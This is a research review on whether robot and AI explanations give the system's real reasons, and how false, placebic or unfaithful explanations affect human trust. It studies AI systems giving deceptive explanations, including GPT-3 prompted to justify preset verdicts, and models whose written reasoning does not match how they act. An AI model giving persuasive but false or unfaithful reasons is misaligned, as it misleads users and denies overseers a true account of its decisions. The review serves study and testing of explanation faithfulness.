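A placebic explanation has the form of a reason but adds no relevant information. In *Exploring the Effect of Explanations during Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation*, Nayyar, Zoloty and colleagues tested one with 240 people in a simulated office. The robot first led each person to a meeting room by a roundabout route, including a figure of eight around some cubicles, to show that it could make mistakes. When an emergency began, a crowd ran left while the robot pointed right and gave one of four messages, with 60 people receiving each message.

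| What the robot said | Share who followed it |
|---|---|
| Nothing (figure from an earlier study) | 12% |
| "Would you like to follow me?" | 22% |
| The same, "because I am a robot" | 25% |
| The same, "because I am an emergency robot" | 32% |
| The same, "because I know the closest exit" | 44% |

The placebic reason, "because I am a robot", raised the share of people who followed by three percentage points over the bare request. That is about two people and could easily be chance. The reason about the exit doubled the share, and that difference was statistically significant. The content of the reason therefore mattered more than its presence. The researchers state in their summary that even uninformative messages increase following, but they concede later that this result was not significant.

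The most successful reason, "I know the closest exit", was one that the robot had not used. The robot always went to the exit on the right, whatever message it gave. The message was also misleading about the building, because the two exits were equally far away. Participants had no way to know this, so their behaviour shows that an unused reason can persuade people who cannot check it, but not how they would react if they learned the truth.

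In a second experiment, with 120 people, the robot gave either the short message about the exit or a much longer one, which added that it had learned where all the exits were and could use its camera to find the closest unblocked one. The simulated robot did not actually use this method. The longer message didn't help, as 39% of people followed the robot after hearing it, compared with 42% after the short one, and it added about seven seconds to the evacuation. People in a hurry apparently wanted to know where to go and had little use for an explanation of how the robot knew.

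Papenmeier, Englebienne and Seifert (2019), in *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust in AI*, summarise the 1978 study by Langer, Blank and Chanowitz that introduced placebic reasons. People complied with a request almost as often when given a nonsensical reason as when given a meaningful one, and less often when given no reason. But when complying had more serious consequences, people considered the reason, and a meaningful one worked better. This could be why "because I am a robot" had so little effect in an emergency. Nayyar and colleagues, however, expect the stress of a real evacuation to make empty reasons more influential. Their experiment simulated an emergency on a computer, so it can't settle the question.

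People also read explanations less carefully than designers may hope. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) reports that participants in an online study of decision support systems unexpectedly often spent little time on the explanation. Someone who only skims an explanation is unlikely to wonder whether it gives the machine's real reason.

### A summary or a view of the robot's processing

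In *A tale of two explanations*, Edmonds, Gao and colleagues (2019) showed people the information a robot had used to open medicine bottles with safety locks. The robot learned the task from demonstrations by a person wearing a glove that recorded the hand's pose and forces. It learned a symbolic model of the order of steps, such as grasp, push and twist, and a haptic model that predicts the next action from what the gripper senses. It performed best when it used both models.

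The researchers showed 150 people videos of the robot at work. One group saw only the video. Other groups also saw the symbolic steps, the haptic signals or both while the robot worked, or read a text summary after it had finished. Everyone rated their trust, then watched more videos without explanations and tried to predict the robot's actions, choosing from eight options.

| Explanation | Average trust | Correct predictions |
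|---|---|---|
| None | 71.7 | 48% |
| Text summary | 70.1 | 59% |
| Haptic display | 75.7 | 54% |
| Symbolic display | 81.9 | 64% |
| Both displays | 82.6 | 64% |

*A tale of two explanations* concludes that real-time displays of the robot's internal decisions promote trust better than summary text. Fidelity may not explain this result, because the text also differed from the displays in timing, format and detail. Nobody saw a display that misreported the robot's processing, so the experiment cannot show whether such a display would have promoted less trust.

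The haptic display is some evidence against the idea that trust depends on getting the robot's real reason. It showed signals the robot actually used, yet it raised average trust by only four points over the plain video. If the five groups had about 30 people each, the margin of error on a difference between two groups is about nine points, so only the symbolic display's ten-point gain exceeds it, and only just. A list of named steps is easier to follow than a picture of forces on a gripper, so people probably responded to detail they could understand. In Smithsonian magazine's *A New Study Finds People Prefer Robots That Explain Themselves*, two of the researchers likewise interpret the result as a preference for step-by-step explanations.

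A follow-up could test the effect of fidelity by showing all participants the same symbolic display and varying only whether the robot planned with the steps shown or with the haptic model alone.

People can understand a robot better without trusting it more. Those who read the text summary were 11 percentage points better at predicting the robot's actions than those who saw only the video, but they did not trust the robot more.

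### Random reasons

Papenmeier and colleagues varied fidelity directly, though with text classifiers instead of robots. Participants labelled 15 tweets as offensive or inoffensive, then saw a program's verdicts on the same tweets and could change their answers. The program was right 97%, 76% or 3% of the time. Some participants saw the four words that had contributed most to each verdict highlighted, some saw four random words highlighted, and some saw no highlights. The analysis covers 286 people, about 32 for each of the nine combinations of accuracy and highlighting.

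The researchers also checked that the highlights differed in fidelity. The programs repeated their original verdicts at least 97% of the time when given only the four decisive words of each tweet, and 72% to 77% of the time when given four random words. Guessing would match the original verdict about 50% of the time.

The last column shows how often people gave up a correct answer for the program's wrong one, as a share of their opportunities to do so.

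| Program's accuracy | Highlighted words | Self-reported trust | Followed the program into an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 97% | Decisive | 2.7 | 36% |
| 97% | Random | 2.7 | 17% |
| 97% | None | 3.0 | 6% |
| 76% | Decisive | 2.6 | 12% |
| 76% | Random | 2.2 | 13% |
| 76% | None | 2.6 | 11% |
| 3% | Decisive | 1.9 | 7% |
| 3% | Random | 2.0 | 7% |
| 3% | None | 2.0 | 9% |

With the best program, both decisive and random highlights reduced self-reported trust from 3.0 to 2.7. With the program that was right 76% of the time, random highlights reduced trust but decisive ones did not. With the worst program, trust was low regardless of which highlights people saw, if any. Throughout, the program's accuracy affected trust more than the fidelity of its highlights did.

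With the best program, people reported equal trust whether they saw decisive or random words, but they followed the program into an error about twice as often when they saw the decisive ones (36% against 17%), so a faithful explanation made a wrong verdict more convincing. This is a small result, because each person had only one opportunity to follow the best program into an error. The difference comes from about six people, and the researchers call this measure ambiguous.

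Rosenthal and Carter (2020), in *Impact of explanation on trust of a novel mobile robot*, found a similar mismatch between what people report and what they do. They asked supervisors about their trust in the robot and also measured how willing the supervisors were to work on a task of their own while it worked. The second measure picked up changes in trust that the survey answers missed. The explanation's effect faded over several trials, presumably because people could by then judge the robot by its behaviour.

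Random words are a crude form of unfaithful explanation. If a program highlights "the" and "on" to explain why a tweet is offensive, people may trust it less just because it looks broken. The remark about the two unconnected blocks would not look broken to anyone. Papenmeier and colleagues say they did not test explanations that look meaningful but do not match the program, and a true reason that the robot did not use is an explanation of this kind.

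### Visibly wrong reasons

In *What Did My Car Say?*, Kaufman, Broukhim and colleagues (2024) showed 232 people videos of a simulated self-driving car dealing with situations such as construction zones and erratic drivers. Each person saw nine situations in three versions. The car drove identically in all three, but it explained itself correctly in one, gave a wrong reason in another, and misstated both its action and its reason in the third. Participants rated, from 0 to 10, their satisfaction with the explanation and their confidence in the driving, and said whether they would rely on the car in that situation or take control.

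| Example, when the car brakes for a pedestrian | Satisfaction | Confidence in the driving | Would rely on the car |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Braking, a pedestrian is crossing the road." | 6.4 | 5.2 | 37% |
| "Braking, a cyclist is crossing the road." | 3.1 | 3.7 | 24% |
| "Merging right, a cyclist is crossing the road." | 2.2 | 2.8 | 16% |

A wrong reason alone halved satisfaction and lowered confidence in the car's driving by 1.5 points, although the driving had not changed. The researchers found this surprising, but the reaction may have been sensible, because a car that cannot tell a pedestrian from a cyclist could make a worse mistake later.

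The example also shows why this tests whether an explanation is true, not whether it is faithful. Suppose one car mistakes the pedestrian for a cyclist, brakes, and reports what it perceived. Its explanation is false but faithful. Another car recognises the pedestrian and brakes, but a fault in its explanation software produces the word "cyclist", making the explanation both false and unfaithful. A passenger hears the same sentence from both cars, although only the first has a problem with its perception. The experiment gave participants no information about which kind of car they were watching.

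Participants seem to have treated the explanation as evidence about how the car made its decisions. When the car misdescribed its action, satisfaction and confidence ratings each fell about half a point further if the action it described would have caused an accident. An action that the car only mentioned should not matter much to someone who considers the explanation separate from the driving.

A true reason that the planner didn't use would not cause this reaction, since the passenger sees nothing wrong. But if bad explanations make good driving look worse, a good explanation may make a planner look more capable than it is.

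These effects may not be the same size in everyday use. Every participant saw the correct version as well as the wrong ones, which made the mistakes stand out. The participants were also young, with an average age under 24, and many were students.

### Convincing false reasons

The car's mistakes were easy to see. Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024), in *Deceptive AI Systems That Give Explanations Are More Convincing Than Honest AI*, tested false explanations that are harder to detect. Their 1,192 participants each rated 20 news headlines or trivia statements from definitely false to definitely true. After rating each one, they saw an AI system's verdict, alone or with an explanation, and could revise their rating. About half of the explanations were deceptive.

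Deceptive explanations persuaded people more than honest ones did. They also strengthened belief in false headlines more than a wrong verdict without an explanation did. People who did well on a test of careful thinking were not necessarily better protected against deceptive explanations. Participants found explanations less credible when they did not logically support the verdict, which suggests that they paid some attention to the argument even when they could not check the facts.

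The researchers produced both kinds of explanation by giving the language model GPT-3 a statement and having it complete "This is TRUE because..." or "This is FALSE because...". The prompt fixed the verdict before the model wrote any reasons, so even the honest explanations were post hoc justifications rather than reports of how a system had reached a verdict. The experiment compared true reasons with false ones, but both were low in fidelity, so it cannot show how much fidelity matters. It does show that a machine can write persuasive reasons for whichever conclusion it is given.

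One of the published examples casts some doubt on the trivia results, though not on the results for headlines. The paper counts "The black box in a plane is black" as true and treats the explanation that black boxes are bright orange as deceptive. Flight recorders are bright orange, so a participant who believed the "deceptive" explanation was right. If other trivia statements have the same fault, their true explanations were also labelled deceptive.

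### Whether readers can tell which reasons a system used

People can object that a machine did not use the reason it gave only if they can tell that it did not. Recent language models offer a good test, because many write out their reasoning before they answer. Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, examined whether readers can tell which sentences in such a text influenced what the model wrote later.

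The researchers used two openly available models, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen-3, and school-level maths problems. To test whether a sentence depended on an earlier one, they deleted the earlier sentence, kept the rest, and had the model write the later one again. If its meaning changed, it depended on the deleted sentence. They then gave 80 people 50 questions, each asking which one of four earlier sentences had affected a later sentence. A hint showed how the later sentence would have begun without the correct one.

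Participants chose correctly 29% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Nobody got half of the questions right. Neither spending longer on a question nor having a technical background helped. On the 25 questions where at least half of the participants agreed on an answer, that answer was correct only 40% of the time. Participants did better with DeepSeek-R1 (38%) than with Qwen-3 (21%).

One question shows why their task was hard. A man runs 60-metre sprints, and the model writes, "Each sprint is 60 meters." That sentence depended on the remark "Hmm, let me break this down step by step," although a reader might expect it to depend on an earlier sentence that gives the same distance. Without the remark, the model would have started by considering what to find first.

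This example also suggests that the test is stricter than it looks. The original problem also gave the distance, so the model could still find it after the researchers deleted the sentence that repeated it. A reader who chose that sentence may have been right that the model needed the distance and wrong only that it needed the repetition. Some of the poor performance may arise because a model can use a sentence that it could do without.

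Even so, the result suggests that showing people everything may not solve the problem. A robot that plans with such a model could display its complete written reasoning, and a teammate might still pick out the wrong part as the reason for the detour. The tone of the text could make this worse. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), a study of flawed and overconfident reasoning texts, cites earlier findings that a confident or hesitant style strongly affects trust.

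### Feeling that one understands the robot

Readers who misjudge a machine's reasoning may not notice their mistake. *Dynamics of Mental Models* (Gebellí, Garell and colleagues, 2025) followed 31 nurses and nursing assistants who worked with a robot for five weeks. The robot patrolled patients' rooms in a rehabilitation unit and alerted staff on their phones if it found someone on the floor, someone standing alone, or a closed door that should have been open.

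The researchers repeatedly asked the staff how the robot worked and how sure they were of their answers. One question was how the robot detects a closed door. The five options included seeing a flat vertical surface and the correct answer, finding no available path into the room. Staff could learn this by pressing an "explain me more" button after an alert. For those who never pressed it, the researchers counted the question as one whose answer they had no way to learn.

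An introductory tutorial improved understanding of the features it covered. For features it did not cover, the average feeling of understanding still rose from 0.16 to 0.41 on a scale from 0 to 1, while the test score rose only from 0.24 to 0.30, an increase that could be due to chance.

On questions whose answers they had no way to learn, staff who had spent more hours logged in felt they understood the robot better (a correlation of 0.30) but scored worse on the test (−0.40). Those who had worked with the robot for at least a month scored 0.17 on these questions, slightly below the 0.20 expected from guessing. The researchers think people had formed intuitive but wrong ideas that nothing the robot did corrected.

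These correlations come from 67 questionnaires that the same people filled in repeatedly, so they are less certain than if the answers had come from 67 different people. Staff who asked for an explanation also dropped out of the "no way to learn" category, and those who remained may have been less curious. Still, people who feel they understand the robot better do not necessarily understand it better.

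Giving a reason the robot didn't use could produce the same gap. Agreement ratings would not show it, because a teammate who is satisfied with the remark about the two blocks will probably also report understanding the robot. Asking people to predict what the robot will do could reveal it. Suppose someone tells the robot that a crew has reopened a connection between the two blocks, but doesn't say where, and people must predict whether the robot will look for the new route. A robot that reasons about areas could start looking. A robot that only checks positions on its map cannot use the message, because no position on the map has changed. If people who heard the remark are more likely than people who heard the list of piles to predict that this second robot will look, the remark has misled them about the robot.

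### When people find out

In the 2018 survey, approval of a false explanation fell in the groups with a human listener when the teammate would probably learn the truth. People may find out in a different way, if at all, that a robot did not use the reason it gave. A teammate can discover that the left door is clear by walking up to it, but nothing in the building will reveal that the robot never considered how the blocks connect. To find that out, the teammate needs a record of the planning, an admission, or behaviour that does not fit the reason.

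The experiments above provide little evidence about the effects of such a discovery. Kaufman and colleagues' participants saw the mistakes immediately, so they had no earlier trust in the explanation to lose. Danry and colleagues told people about the deception only after they had given all their ratings. Gebellí and colleagues expect people to become frustrated and mistrustful, and perhaps abandon the robot, if a strong illusion of understanding suddenly disappears, but they did not measure this.

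Participants in Rosero and colleagues' study tolerated some falsehoods about the outside world more than deception about the robot itself. "I noticed that the two blocks are not connected, so I went round" would count as deception about the robot, because it implies a thought that never occurred. If the teammate then asks, "Is that how you worked it out?" and the robot says yes, it also conceals how it planned.

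The statement that the two blocks are not connected is harder to classify, because it is true but the teammate may take it as a description of how the robot reasoned. Even if the teammate does, a robot that hides the order in which it searched a map does less harm than one that hides a camera, and people's disapproval probably depends on such differences in harm.

An experiment could measure whether people behave differently after discovering that a robot's explanation did not reflect its actual reasoning. Participants would work with a robot for several rounds and ask about a detour, and the robot would answer that the two blocks are not connected. One group would then see a planning record showing that the robot had used this fact, another would see a record showing that it had not, and a third would see no record. In the next round, the robot would recommend another detour, and the researchers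 would count how many people took it. The first group is necessary because seeing any record could change people's trust. Someone who learns that the robot checked thousands of positions may be impressed by its thoroughness or alarmed by its lack of common sense, whatever they think of the reason it gave.

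## Checking whether the stated reason was the one the robot used

A planning record can help show whether a robot used the reason it gave, but not every robot keeps one, and the record isn't always enough on its own. The right test depends on how the robot chooses its actions.

### Changing a fact and planning again

With a classical planner, the tester looks up the stated fact in the robot's model, changes only that fact and runs the planner again. If the plan stays the same, it did not depend on that fact alone. It also helps to run the planner once with no change, because some planners break ties at random or stop at a time limit, and can return different plans for the same problem.

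In the damaged building, clearing any one of the three piles opens a shorter route, so the plan depends on each of them.

The claim that the left door is blocked fails at the first step, because the robot's model records the door as clear. A tester who skipped this step could block the left door on the original map, which has no rubble, and find that this also produces the 14-move route. That result shows only that a blocked door would have been a good reason for the detour. The test has to start instead from the robot's actual model and remove the stated reason.

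The remark that the two blocks are not connected is harder to test, because the model has no entry for "connected" that the tester could change. The tester has to change positions on the map until the blocks connect. Clearing any one pile does this and also shortens the route, so the remark passes the test. But if the tester instead removes a wall that opens an upper route of 20 moves, the blocks connect and the robot still takes the 14-move detour. Strictly, the plan depends on there being no upper route shorter than 14 moves.

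Changing one fact at a time can also miss a reason. If two piles lay on the 8-move route, clearing only one would leave the plan at 14 moves, and the tester might wrongly conclude that neither mattered. Testing facts in groups avoids this, but ten facts form 1,023 possible groups.

Marfil and colleagues sort questions for robots using Pearl and Mackenzie's "ladder of causation", whose rungs are seeing, doing and imagining. Asking what the robot would have done without the rubble belongs on the top rung, because it concerns an alternative to what has already happened. Only three of the nine approaches to robot explanation in their table reach that rung.

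### Reading the search record

Replanning shows what a plan depends on, but not which facts the planner used. The remark about the two blocks passes this test even though the planner did not use it.

The search record can show whether the robot used the stated reason. If the planner works position by position, the record should show that it tried to move into each pile and rejected the move because the position was not clear, and it will contain nothing about areas.

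| Stated reason | Is it in the robot's model? | Does the plan change without it? | Is it in the search record? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rubble on the 8-move route | Yes | Yes, to 8 moves | Yes |
| Rubble on all three routes | Yes | Yes, to 8 moves | Yes |
| The two blocks are not connected in the upper part | No, but it follows from the model | Yes, if the tester clears a pile | No |
| The left door is blocked | No, the door is clear | There is nothing to take away | No |

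The search record can also mislead. Some planners first compute the distance from every position to the goal, taking the rubble into account, and then use these distances as the heuristic. The search then follows the 14-move route directly and never explores the area behind the left door. The rubble affected the plan when the program computed the distances, so the tester also needs a record of that step.

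Replanning can also show that a stated reason, though true, was not the one the robot used. If the planner tried the lower part of the building first and stopped at the first route it found, clearing the three piles does not change the route it chooses.

### Reading reasons off beliefs, desires and intentions

A belief-desire-intention (BDI) robot chooses actions by checking its beliefs against conditions a programmer wrote, and an explanation program can report those same conditions.

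In *Effective Explanations for Belief-Desire-Intention Robots*, each of the robot's plans has a triggering event, a list of steps, and a condition that must hold before the robot adopts the plan. Plans can contain smaller plans. To explain a surprising action, the program collects the conditions that led to it through this hierarchy, then finds the next step that will change one of them. In the dishwasher example, the condition is that the door is closed, and the step is opening it.

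Even this method needs checking, because its published formula, taken literally, could omit the condition that triggered the action. The accompanying text includes the current plan's own condition, but the formula collects only the conditions of the larger plans that contain that plan.

In *Contrastive Explanations of BDI Agents*, Winikoff (2026) explains an agent's actions using a tree of goals and choices. In his example, an agent can get coffee from the kitchen, which requires a staff card, from the office of a colleague, Ann, if she is there, or from a shop, which costs money. The agent fetches its own staff card and goes to the kitchen. Asked why it fetched the card, it can give six factors: it wanted kitchen coffee, it had its own card, a staff card was available, Ann was not in her office, it preferred its own card to a colleague's, and it preferred kitchen coffee to shop coffee.

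The two preferences are less certain than the rest of the explanation to reflect the agent's reasoning. Rather than looking them up, the program infers that the agent preferred the option it took to any other that was available. If the agent's software takes the first available option on a list, it never compared the options, so the stated preferences played no part in its choice. Programmers can avoid this problem by marking, in Winikoff's trees, the choices where the agent considers options in a fixed order. Winikoff also notes that recording how each option affects the agent's values would allow more precise explanations.

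### What people thought of these explanations, and what short ones lose

The 2025 study asked 33 people from academic institutions to rate six kinds of explanation for surprising actions by a kitchen robot.

| What the explanation contained | Average usefulness out of 5 |
|---|---|
| The key circumstances behind the action | 4.38 |
| The same, plus an unnecessary later action | 4.06 |
| Many of the robot's current beliefs | 3.88 |
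| Many of its current intentions | 3.34 |
| A high-level goal | 1.59 |
| The action alone | 1.53 |

People wanted to know the circumstances that explained the action and found a longer list of beliefs less useful. Each extra point of surprise on a five-point scale roughly tripled the odds that they wanted an explanation.

Winikoff shortens explanations by asking what the listener expected instead. If the question is why the agent fetched its own card rather than a colleague's, the program drops every factor that applies equally to both. The two remaining factors are that the agent had its own card and that it preferred to use it. Across 1,000 randomly generated trees, the typical short explanation stayed about the same length even as full explanations grew beyond ten factors.

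Winikoff analyzed responses from 104 people who read about a search-and-rescue drone and a robot making pancakes. Those who read short explanations trusted the systems roughly half a point more, on a five-point scale, than those who read full ones. When people compared the two kinds directly, they preferred the short one in two of the six scenarios and the full one in two others, with no clear preference in the remaining two. In two scenarios, people who read a full explanation were less confident that the system had acted correctly than people who read none. Winikoff excluded 27 people whose answers to different trust questions did not match, which may have biased these results because trust was also one of the outcomes.

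The short explanation is no less true than the full one, which includes all the same factors. But it omits whatever the two alternatives have in common, which the listener may have wanted to know. In one scenario, the robot flipped a pancake with a spatula, and the short explanation compared this with tossing it. That explanation left out that the pancake was ready to flip, and participants preferred the full version. Winikoff suggests that participants may not have had tossing in mind as the alternative.

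The omission also makes mistakes harder to spot. A robot that wrongly believes the pancake is ready gives the same short explanation as one that is right. In the coffee example, the short answer leaves out Ann, so nobody would notice if she had been in her office all along.

### When a separate program writes the explanation

Some robots have a learned controller, which turns sensor readings directly into movements, and a second program that writes explanations. The second program may learn from sentences people wrote about recordings of driving. It can then pick up the habit of writing "the car slows down because the light is red" whenever a red light and a slowing car appear together.

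Even if the controller had actually reacted to the brake lights of the car in front, the sentence would still be fluent and fit both the scene and the action. Its fluency is therefore not evidence that it gives the controller's real reason.

*Textual Explanations for Self-Driving Vehicles* (Kim, Rohrbach and colleagues, 2018) distinguishes introspective explanations, which draw on the internal state of the system that acted, from rationalisations, which justify its behaviour after the fact. The researchers' controller weighted some parts of the camera image more heavily than others, and they trained the explanation program to focus on the same parts. This ties the explanation more closely to the controller, but one part of the image can contain both the traffic light and the car in front. A tester could check which one made the controller brake by removing the traffic light from the images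 and seeing whether it still brakes.

### Robots that write out their reasoning first

A vision-language-action model turns camera images and an instruction in words into movements. Some of these models generate reasoning text before they act, and the part that produces the movement receives this text along with the images. The text can therefore influence the action, unlike a caption that another program adds later. But the model can also rely mainly on the images and make little use of the text.

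*Do What You Say* (2025) defines the resulting gap as a mismatch between the written plan and the physical outcome of the robot's actions. Checking for such mismatches is the simplest test, but a match does not prove that the robot used the text. Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, distinguish functional reasoning, which improves the robot's performance, from faithful reasoning, which reflects how the robot chose its action. They check five links in a driving model's output:

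- the description of the scene matches the image
- the justification follows from the description
- the stated manoeuvre follows from the justification
- the path matches the manoeuvre
- the path matches the justification

By their definition, faithful reasoning passes all five checks, but a model that computes its path some other way can pass them too. Their definition also requires more than that the robot used the text, because the action must depend on the images only through the text. A model that used both its written reasoning and the road images directly would not count as faithful, even if the reasoning affected its action.

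Foutter and colleagues then rewarded a model for passing the checks during training. On new driving scenes from Germany, the share of outputs that passed all five rose from 28% to 61%. In a harder test, they edited hazards such as fires and falling cyclists into 66 scenes. Their model both recognised the hazard and responded for that reason in 7.6% of cases, compared with 4.6% for Alpamayo-1.5, an openly available driving model. That is about five scenes against three, so the 1.6-fold improvement they report is weak evidence that more consistent reasoning is also more faithful.

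### Editing the reasoning of driving models

A more direct test is to change the text and see whether the movement changes. Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) did this with four driving models in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*. They kept the images fixed and altered the reasoning each model had written. In some cases they changed the decision it stated, for example from "nudge left" to "nudge right". In others they deleted the text or replaced it with meaningless filler.

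A model may react to any new wording, so for each scene they subtracted the effect of a paraphrase:

Effect of an edit = shift in the path after the edit − shift in the path after a paraphrase

The table gives this effect as a percentage of the shift caused by blanking the cameras. The last column shows how often the unedited path ended on the side (left or right) that the model had stated.

| Model | Largest effect of changing the meaning | Effect of deleting the text | Path went the stated way |
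|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA | 10% | 26% | 66 of 74 |
| Alpamayo-R1 | 15% | 7% | 59 of 121 |
| Alpamayo-1.5 | 19% | 0% | 71 of 155 |
| ORION (different scenes) | 4% | 7% | Too few cases |

AutoVLA usually drove the way it had stated, but changing the statement affected its driving much less than deleting it did. Its text and its path probably agree mainly because both come from the same images. Alpamayo-1.5 reacted most to changes in meaning, yet its stated direction predicted its path no better than chance. Checking whether reasoning and action agree is therefore a poor substitute for testing whether the action depends on the reasoning.

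The coin-toss result may partly reflect how the researchers measured direction. They used the side on which the path ended, but a car that nudges left within its lane can still end up on the right if the road bends that way.

Blanking the cameras is a drastic change, so the 19% figure does not measure how much of the decision came from the reasoning. The altered text also contradicts what the cameras show, so a model that gives priority to its cameras may be behaving sensibly.

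Removing an object from the images avoids this conflict and is the closest equivalent to clearing a pile of rubble and planning again. Manalu and colleagues removed objects that three of the models had cited in their reasoning, such as a stopped vehicle. The new reasoning never treated the removed object as still present, but the path did not always match the new reasoning. They give an example of this mismatch but don't report how often it occurred.

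Other studies also found that the written reasoning had little influence on the plan. *CausalDriveBench* (2026) reports that the model produced nearly identical paths whether the reasoning prescribed emergency braking or hard acceleration, as long as it had camera images or data on the car's recent movement. In *More Than Meets the Eye?* (2025), Song, Huai and colleagues found that removing the reasoning barely changed planning scores, while removing information about the car's motion and its navigation instructions lowered them sharply. They suggest that the reasoning is a by-product of training. But they compared models trained with and without reasoning, which, as Manalu and colleagues point out, cannot show whether a given model's path depends on what it wrote.

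### Correcting the reasoning instead of corrupting it

Karnik, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning Helps Action*, steered models towards correct reasoning. While Alpamayo 1.5 wrote its reasoning, a second model estimated whether the text would turn out correct and, if not, made better continuations more likely. The share of finished reasoning that a third model judged correct rose from 76% to 90%.

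In 300 difficult simulated drives, the collision rate fell from 15.3% to 10.7%, or about 14 fewer drives with a collision. The driving model did not change, so if the improvement is real, the text must have influenced the driving. The researchers had selected these drives because the unsteered car strayed far from the recorded route, so a second attempt might have gone better by chance. But choosing the best of four finished texts left the collision rate at 15.3%, which suggests chance is not the whole explanation.

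This result is compatible with the small effects of editing. A slightly different path changes the images the car receives next, so small differences can accumulate over a drive. Correct reasoning also agrees with the images, while the corrupted reasoning in the other experiments conflicted with them.

Karnik and colleagues got a very different result with DeepThinkVLA, a model that controls a robot arm. They ran the same 100 simulated tasks with different text in place of its reasoning.

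| Reasoning the arm received | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| Its own | 86% |
| Correct reasoning | 89% |
| Reasoning with one type of claim reversed | 87% to 91% |
| Gibberish | 90% |
| None | 91% |

None of the results differed by a statistically significant amount from those with the arm's own reasoning, though effects of up to about ten points could have gone undetected. Editing the text changed the gripper commands in about a fifth to a quarter of the edited steps, but the movements did not shift in the direction the text described.

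In a larger set of simulated tasks, the researchers checked what the gripper did after the model wrote that it would grasp or release something. The gripper moved as stated 9% of the time, moved the opposite way 15% of the time and barely moved in the remaining 76%. The 9% probably understates how often the gripper did what the model wrote, because the check covered only the next ten movement steps, and the arm may still be approaching an object it is about to grasp.

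### The same robot can use its reasoning in one task and not in another

In *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions* (2026), Trinh, Azam and colleagues tested DeepThinkVLA on ten simulated tasks that all start from the same scene, so the images cannot show which task the arm should do. They also replaced the objects named in the instruction, so "turn on the stove" became "turn on the cream cheese box". In one condition, they then inserted the reasoning the model writes when it receives the correct instruction.

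| Instruction | Reasoning | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Correct | 97.3% |
| Correct | Wrong objects | 76.5% |
| Wrong objects | Written from the wrong instruction | 11.5% |
| Wrong objects | Correct | 59.3% |

Correct reasoning raised success from 11.5% to 59.3%, and all ten tasks improved. Nothing else in the robot's input named the right goal, so its actions must have depended on the content of the text. The size of the effect is less certain, because the correct reasoning replaced misleading reasoning, and runs with no reasoning at all might have succeeded more than 11.5% of the time. Trinh and colleagues had predicted that success would come within 5 to 15 percentage points of the clean runs, but it was 38 points below them.

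In Karnik and colleagues' experiment, the arm always had a correct instruction and could probably manage without its written reasoning. Trinh and colleagues' other results fit this explanation. When the instruction was correct, putting the wrong objects into the reasoning lowered performance by about 20 points in the ten tasks where only language identifies the goal, but by only 3 to 6 points in three other sets of tasks.

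How faithfully a model's written reasoning reflects its actual reasoning can therefore vary between settings, so a test in one setting may not apply to another. All of these experiments used recordings or simulators instead of physical robots.

### Text-only models and the problem of finding the decision

A text-only model acts by choosing between named options, which are easier to interpret than a robot's movements, but its stated decision is still easy to misread. *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason* (2026) compared language models' stated conclusions with their actions. When a program extracted the conclusion from ordinary prose, the extracted conclusion appeared to conflict with the action 26% of the time for one model and 22% for another. When the models had to label their decision explicitly, the conflict fell to 0.7% and 1.8%.

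Most of the apparent conflict came from errors in the extraction program. If a model wrote that it could call but that raising was stronger, the program sometimes recorded the wrong option.

Carrying out a movement is harder than repeating a choice, so these low figures do not show that robots follow their written reasoning. But the measurement problem may affect robot studies too. Karnik and colleagues searched for keywords to find statements about grasping and braking, and a sentence can mention releasing an object without meaning that the robot should release it now. An explicit label for the next action would reduce such errors.

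### Testing a searching robot that writes its reasoning

Suppose the robot in the damaged building ran on a vision-language-action model and, before taking the detour, wrote that the two blocks are not connected. A tester could start the robot from the same position several times, making one change each time: rewording the sentence, reversing its meaning, deleting it, or removing a pile of rubble from the images and letting the robot write new reasoning.

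If reversing the sentence changes the route but rewording it does not, the robot probably used the sentence's meaning. If deleting it changes the route but reversing it does not, the robot needs some text there, but the meaning has little effect. If only clearing the pile of rubble changes the route, the robot probably relied on what it saw and not on the sentence, even though the sentence gives a true reason. The tester should repeat these tests where the cameras can't see the rubble and the robot knows of it only from a message, because the written reasoning may matter much more there.

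## Deciding what the robot should say

A test can show whether a robot used the reason it gave, but neither a test nor a survey alone can settle whether the robot must give the reason it used. Few people in the 2018 survey objected when the robot gave a true reason it had not used, but they were judging one message in one emergency, and people can approve of a practice without having thought about its drawbacks. The robot's designer has to choose for all its listeners, including some who will rely on it for years and some who will hear of it only after an accident.

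### The case for requiring the real reason

Langley (2019), in *Explainable, Normative, and Justified Agency*, asks whether plausible reasons constructed afterwards are acceptable when nobody can interpret how a machine decides. He answers that only genuine insight into why the machine acted is acceptable. He barely argues for this at that point, but the start of his paper suggests an argument. People will need convincing that autonomous machines share their aims. A justification written after the fact is poor evidence of shared aims, because a program could write an equally good one for a machine with different aims.

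In one of his examples, a self-driving car swerves into another car and explains that this was the only way to avoid a jaywalker. Suppose we change the example so that there was a jaywalker, but the car never detected him and swerved because of a sensor fault. The explanation is still true and still justifies the swerve, so it has the same status as the remark about the two blocks. But accepting it here would be dangerous, because the passengers would trust the car to avoid the next jaywalker and the manufacturer would have no reason to look for the fault.

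Arnold, Kasenberg and Scheutz (2021), in *Explaining in Time*, make a similar point about a robot that drops something. It may have fumbled, or let go because it wrongly believed a user had told it to. A fumble calls for work on the gripper, while the mistaken belief calls for work on how the robot understands speech. They also describe a delivery robot in Pittsburgh that blocked a curb ramp and left a student in a wheelchair stuck. The robot was waiting for the crossing light where its makers had set it to wait, and they promised to change its map. "The light is red" would have been a truthful explanation, but it would not have shown anyone that the map needed changing.

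The real reason also matters for deciding who is responsible. In another of their examples, a robot with a low battery stays still because a child is blocking its charging station. Without an explanation, this looks like a failure to recharge. But a robot that had frozen because of a defect could give the same explanation, and anyone who checked would find the child there and mistake the defect for good conduct. Arnold and colleagues are particularly critical of robots that say things like "I'm just trying to help" when no such norm guides their software, and call these explanations "crass and manipulative".

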